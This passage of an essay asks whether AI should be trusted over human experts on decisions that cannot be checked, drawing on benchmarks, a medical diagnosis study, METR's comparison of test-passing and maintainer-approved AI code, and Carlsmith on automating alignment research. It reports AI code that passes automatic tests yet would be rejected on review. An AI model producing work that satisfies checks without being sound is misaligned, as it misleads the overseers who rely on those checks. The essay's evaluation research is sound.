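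The two scores come from slightly different tests, because Epoch corrected 12 problems and removed 7 in June 2026. But a perfect solver would have lost at most 19 points to these errors and scored at least 62% on the original 50 problems, so the errors cannot explain a score of 5%. Leaked answers do not obviously explain the rise either. OpenAI had access to 28 of the 48 private problems in the original version. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of those and 55% of the ones Epoch had withheld, and Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that the difference was not statistically significant.

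Microsoft's study of medical diagnosis, published in *Science* in October 2026, compared AI directly with people, using 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The Korean journalist 박 (2026) reports in *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* that Microsoft's system was right in 83% of them, compared with 36% for general physicians who could use textbooks and search the internet, and 22% for those who could not. On emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%.

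*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, describes how the researchers made diagnosis checkable. The published final diagnosis for each case served as the criterion. The physician or AI system started with a few sentences about the patient, asked questions, ordered tests and then committed to one diagnosis. A language model with the full case file released only the findings that the diagnostician asked for. A second model compared the diagnosis with the published one on a five-point scale written by physicians. A score of 4 or 5 counted as correct because treatment would be largely the same as for the published diagnosis. When physicians graded 112 of the diagnoses themselves, they disagreed with the model's grading on five.

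The physicians in the study were generalists, whereas a hospital would normally give such cases to specialists or a team. A correct diagnosis is also only part of patient care, and as EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes, the simulation did not establish patient outcomes. When a doctor chooses between two treatments, the outcome of the other treatment is not observed, as with the ministry's decision.

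AI has improved in many other fields too. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports record results in computer use, software engineering, cybersecurity, science and professional work. But in forecasting, which is closer to the ministry's problem than algebra is, the best systems are only as good as the best people.

### How far skill carries over

Models that do well on one task tend to do well on others. In the consistency tests by Paleka and colleagues, models that knew more also tended to forecast better. The relationship is looser among the leading models. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* uses an index that combines results from many benchmarks. GPT-6 Astra leads overall with 166 to Claude Fable 5.1's 164. Its 170 in mathematics is a record, but it trails Fable 164 to 167 in software.

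These figures compare models with one another, and the argument needs a comparison between AI and people. The invented scores below show the difference.

| | Checkable task | Uncheckable task |
|---|---|---|
| Weak model | 50% | 20% |
| Average model | 70% | 30% |
| Strong model | 90% | 40% |
| Human experts | 60% | 50% |

Across the three models, the two scores correlate perfectly. Yet the strong model beats the experts by 30 points on the checkable task and loses to them by 10 on the uncheckable one. Only someone who knew the answers could fill in the last column, so researchers have measured correlations only between tasks that somebody could score.

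The argument therefore depends on how much each side's performance drops:

AI's lead on the uncheckable task = its lead on the checkable task − (AI's drop − people's drop).

In the table, the strong model drops by 50 points and the experts by 10, which turns a lead of 30 into a deficit of 10. In Microsoft's hard cases, the AI led physicians by 47 points, so it would fall behind them at a related task, such as choosing treatments, only if its score dropped by over 47 points more than theirs. In forecasting, AI starts about level with superforecasters, so any larger drop than theirs would put it behind. The presumption is therefore strongest when AI has a large lead on a very similar task.

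A large drop in AI scores does not by itself show that people are better. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom tested models on 68 open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. Most open problems ask for a proof, which a computer can't check against a stored answer, so the models had to write their proofs in Lean, a language that lets a program verify every step. With a budget of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra solved 3%, far below its 97.6% on Tier 4, and four other models solved none. But Bloom had picked problems that no mathematician had solved, so the human score was zero by design. Models also got no credit for a correct argument that they could not put into Lean.

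### Practice where answers exist

Training methods give a reason to expect AI's performance to drop more than people's on uncheckable tasks. Developers train models partly by having them attempt a problem many times, marking each attempt automatically, and making the successful approaches more likely. This works for tasks that a program can mark, such as sums or code with tests, but not for a ten-year health strategy, whose results come too late and too rarely to train on. AI may therefore have improved most on the tasks that benchmarks measure. If so, a relationship between checkable and uncheckable skill in older models may not hold for newer ones, just as a surrogate index can fail when a programme changes the early indicator in a new way.

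Software is a good place to look for this gap, because researchers can grade the same code both with automatic tests and by human review. METR, a research organization that measures what AI systems can do, compared the two in its *Research Update* (2025). An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects, which had taken the projects' own programmers an average of 1.3 hours each. The agent's code passed the programmers' tests 38% of the time. METR's staff then reviewed one attempt at each of 15 tasks and judged none good enough to add to the project as it stood.

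Four of the 15 had passed all the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had poor documentation. METR estimated that each would take 26 minutes to fix, so the agent had done much of the work. But the sample was tiny, the reviewers came from outside the projects, and METR did not review human code in the same way.

The follow-up, METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), dealt with all three weaknesses. Four programmers who maintain three open-source projects reviewed 296 pieces of AI-written code from five models and 47 pieces of human-written code that the projects had accepted years earlier. The programmers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each piece, and they approved only 68% of the human code. METR divided each model's approval rate by that figure, so a model whose code the programmers approved 34% of the time would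 score 34/68 = 50%.

Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI code that passed the tests. On average, the models scored 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the tests. Automatic tests can also be too strict because programmers often write them to check for one particular solution, as OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations* points out. But when maintainers looked at code that had failed the tests, they found a wrongly rejected solution for only one of 27 tasks.

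This is the best evidence that AI's performance drops more than people's when a reviewer replaces a test. All of the human code passed the tests by definition, and 68% of it passed review. Of the AI code that passed the tests, about half that share passed review. METR warns that the comparison is not equal, because people had revised their code after feedback and the models had a single attempt. Some of the faults were also matters of style, which better instructions might fix.

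HealthDay's *Large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026) describes a related study, in which Arya Rao of Harvard Medical School and colleagues tested language models at several stages of a medical case. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses*, all 21 models gave the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time but did poorly at listing the conditions a doctor should consider along the way. Someone who saw only the final diagnoses would have overestimated how much the models could help a doctor who was still unsure.

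### Research that only argument can judge

In the 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith considers whether AI could do the research needed to make AI systems safe. Carlsmith divides research by how people evaluate it. In some fields, they can track a number, such as a model's error rate. In what Carlsmith calls normal science, they can run experiments or check mathematics. In conceptual research, which includes philosophy, futurism and some political debate, they have no such tests and can only think about a claim and argue over it.

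The division between normal science and conceptual research depends on how work can be evaluated, not on how much thought it requires. Einstein's theory of relativity was a great conceptual advance, but it counts as normal science here because physicists could test its predictions. A forecast about 2040 has a right answer, but it counts as conceptual research today because nobody can learn that answer in time to use it. The ministry's choice would be mostly conceptual.

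Carlsmith thinks people have a good record of evaluating normal science but a weak one for conceptual research, where experts keep disagreeing for generations. This is a problem for the presumption because developers lack a reliable signal to train on, and the ministry can't reliably notice if the AI is worse than it seems. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that on tasks without clear criteria, where human judgment is systematically flawed, AI research will contain systematic errors that nobody detects, even if the AI is not trying to deceive anyone.

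None of this shows that AI is worse than people at conceptual work. Carlsmith finds current models decent at philosophy and says it is not yet clear that conceptual research will be harder to automate. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of his essay, *Can we safely automate alignment research*, objected that ordinary science also depends heavily on conceptual progress, citing conflicting measurements of how long the brain takes to reabsorb certain chemicals. If that is right, a system that does good experimental science must already have some conceptual skill. But an experiment can expose a bad concept before it does much harm, and the ministry would have no experiment to rely on.

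### Checkable steps within an uncheckable decision

Defenders of the presumption can reply that a strategic decision depends on smaller questions that someone could check. The ministry's plan depends on the number of smokers, the price of a clinic, what a trial found and whether the arithmetic is right. An adviser who makes fewer mistakes on these questions should give better advice overall.

Suppose a plan has 20 such steps and fails if any of them is wrong. A person who gets each step right 97% of the time, independently, gets all 20 right in 0.97²⁰ ≈ 54% of plans. An AI system that is right 99% of the time gets all 20 right in 0.99²⁰ ≈ 82%. If the plan also depends on one uncheckable judgment, such as how far poor districts will trust the new clinics, and the person gets that right 80% of the time, the person's whole plan is sound in 0.97²⁰ × 0.80 ≈ 43.5% of cases. The AI would match this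 even if it got the uncheckable judgment right only about 53% of the time.

So a system can be much worse than people at the uncheckable part and still produce better plans. But the ministry doesn't have to take the whole plan from one adviser. If the AI did the 20 checkable steps and the officials made the final judgment, the plan would be sound in 0.82 × 0.80 ≈ 65% of cases. The reply therefore supports using AI for the checkable steps, and gives no reason to let it make the uncheckable judgment as well. (Real plans rarely divide so neatly, since the choice of which facts to look up is itself a judgment.)

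### Whether newer models close the gap

All the code in METR's studies came from models released before late 2025. Later models may be better at transferring their skill to tasks that are harder to check. METR suggests this could happen if AI judges can score qualities such as clear documentation well enough for developers to train on them. Carlsmith also considers it possible that training on tasks with exact scores will eventually produce general abilities that transfer to everything else.

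METR's figures do not settle whether this is happening. From Claude 4 Opus to Claude 4.5 Sonnet, most of the improvement was in code quality, which the tests had not measured. Across all five models, however, the maintainers' scores rose more slowly than the test scores, so the gap widened by 9.6 percentage points a year (standard error 5.5). The estimate falls to 4.1 points (standard error 12.1) when METR includes only models that were the best available at their release. In Epoch's more recent tests on its own staff's work, models that had solved nearly all of Tier 4 still fell short of the standard for employees, which is a reason to doubt that the gap has closed, although those tasks had no automatic score for comparison.

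### The experts' own record

The objections so far concern AI, but the human experts we would otherwise trust are also unproven at uncheckable work. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Philip Tetlock tested 284 people who made their living by commenting or advising on political and economic trends, collecting more than 82,000 probability forecasts from them over nearly two decades. Many of the forecasts were about whether things such as a country's growth or political freedom would increase, decrease or stay about the same.

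When Tetlock scored experts' forecasts, the average expert did about as well as someone guessing at random, and simple rules that extended recent trends did better. About 15% of the events that experts called impossible happened, and about 25% of those they called certain did not. The experts' reputations, relevant degrees and years of experience had not made their forecasts reliable, and neither they nor their clients could have known this before the forecasts were scored.

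The ministry therefore has no more reason to trust its officials by default than to trust the AI. Tetlock's result also lowers the level that the AI has to reach, but it does not show that the AI reaches it, since both advisers could be close to guessing. The study tested forecasts, so the officials might still be good at choosing the ministry's aims. Superforecasters do much better than the average expert, so a careful ministry would compare the AI with both groups and with a simple rule.

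### Tasks judged first and checked later

To test the presumption, researchers need tasks that experts judge without knowing the answers and that someone checks afterwards. The study that carried out research ideas was one such test, and the AI's lead in the early ratings disappeared. Mathematics could supply another. Adamczewski and Bloom describe a project called First Proof, in which 30 referees graded 39 AI-written proofs without a computer's help. If researchers later translated those proofs into Lean, along with human proofs graded by the same referees, they could count how often the referees accepted false proofs by AI and by humans.

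박 reports that Microsoft has begun a study with real patients at a Boston hospital. If the study measures how patients fare, it could show how much of the system's lead in diagnosis carries over to their care.

A more direct test of the training problem would compare the same model before and after practice on checkable tasks. If practice raised its score on coding tests from 50% to 80%, and the share of its business proposals that later succeeded from 40% to 43%, the gain on proposals would be only a tenth of the gain on coding. If the share of successful proposals rose to 65% instead, the worry about training would look much weaker.

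The ministry's best test cases might be finished randomized trials with unpublished results. Each trial would compare two health programmes and so estimate the gap between Y(a) and Y(b), and neither the officials nor the AI could have seen that estimate. Before publication, both would predict which programme did better. If the AI was right in 70% of 200 trials and the officials in 60%, and their errors were independent, they would disagree in about 92. The AI would be right in 56 of those and the officials in 36. If the two were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about one time in twenty.

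Researchers could also sort questions by how long they take to resolve. If the AI led by 20 points on questions that resolved within a month, 12 points within a year and 4 points within five years, the ministry should not assume that it leads at all on questions that take ten years. If the lead stayed near 20 points throughout, following the AI by default would be much easier to defend.
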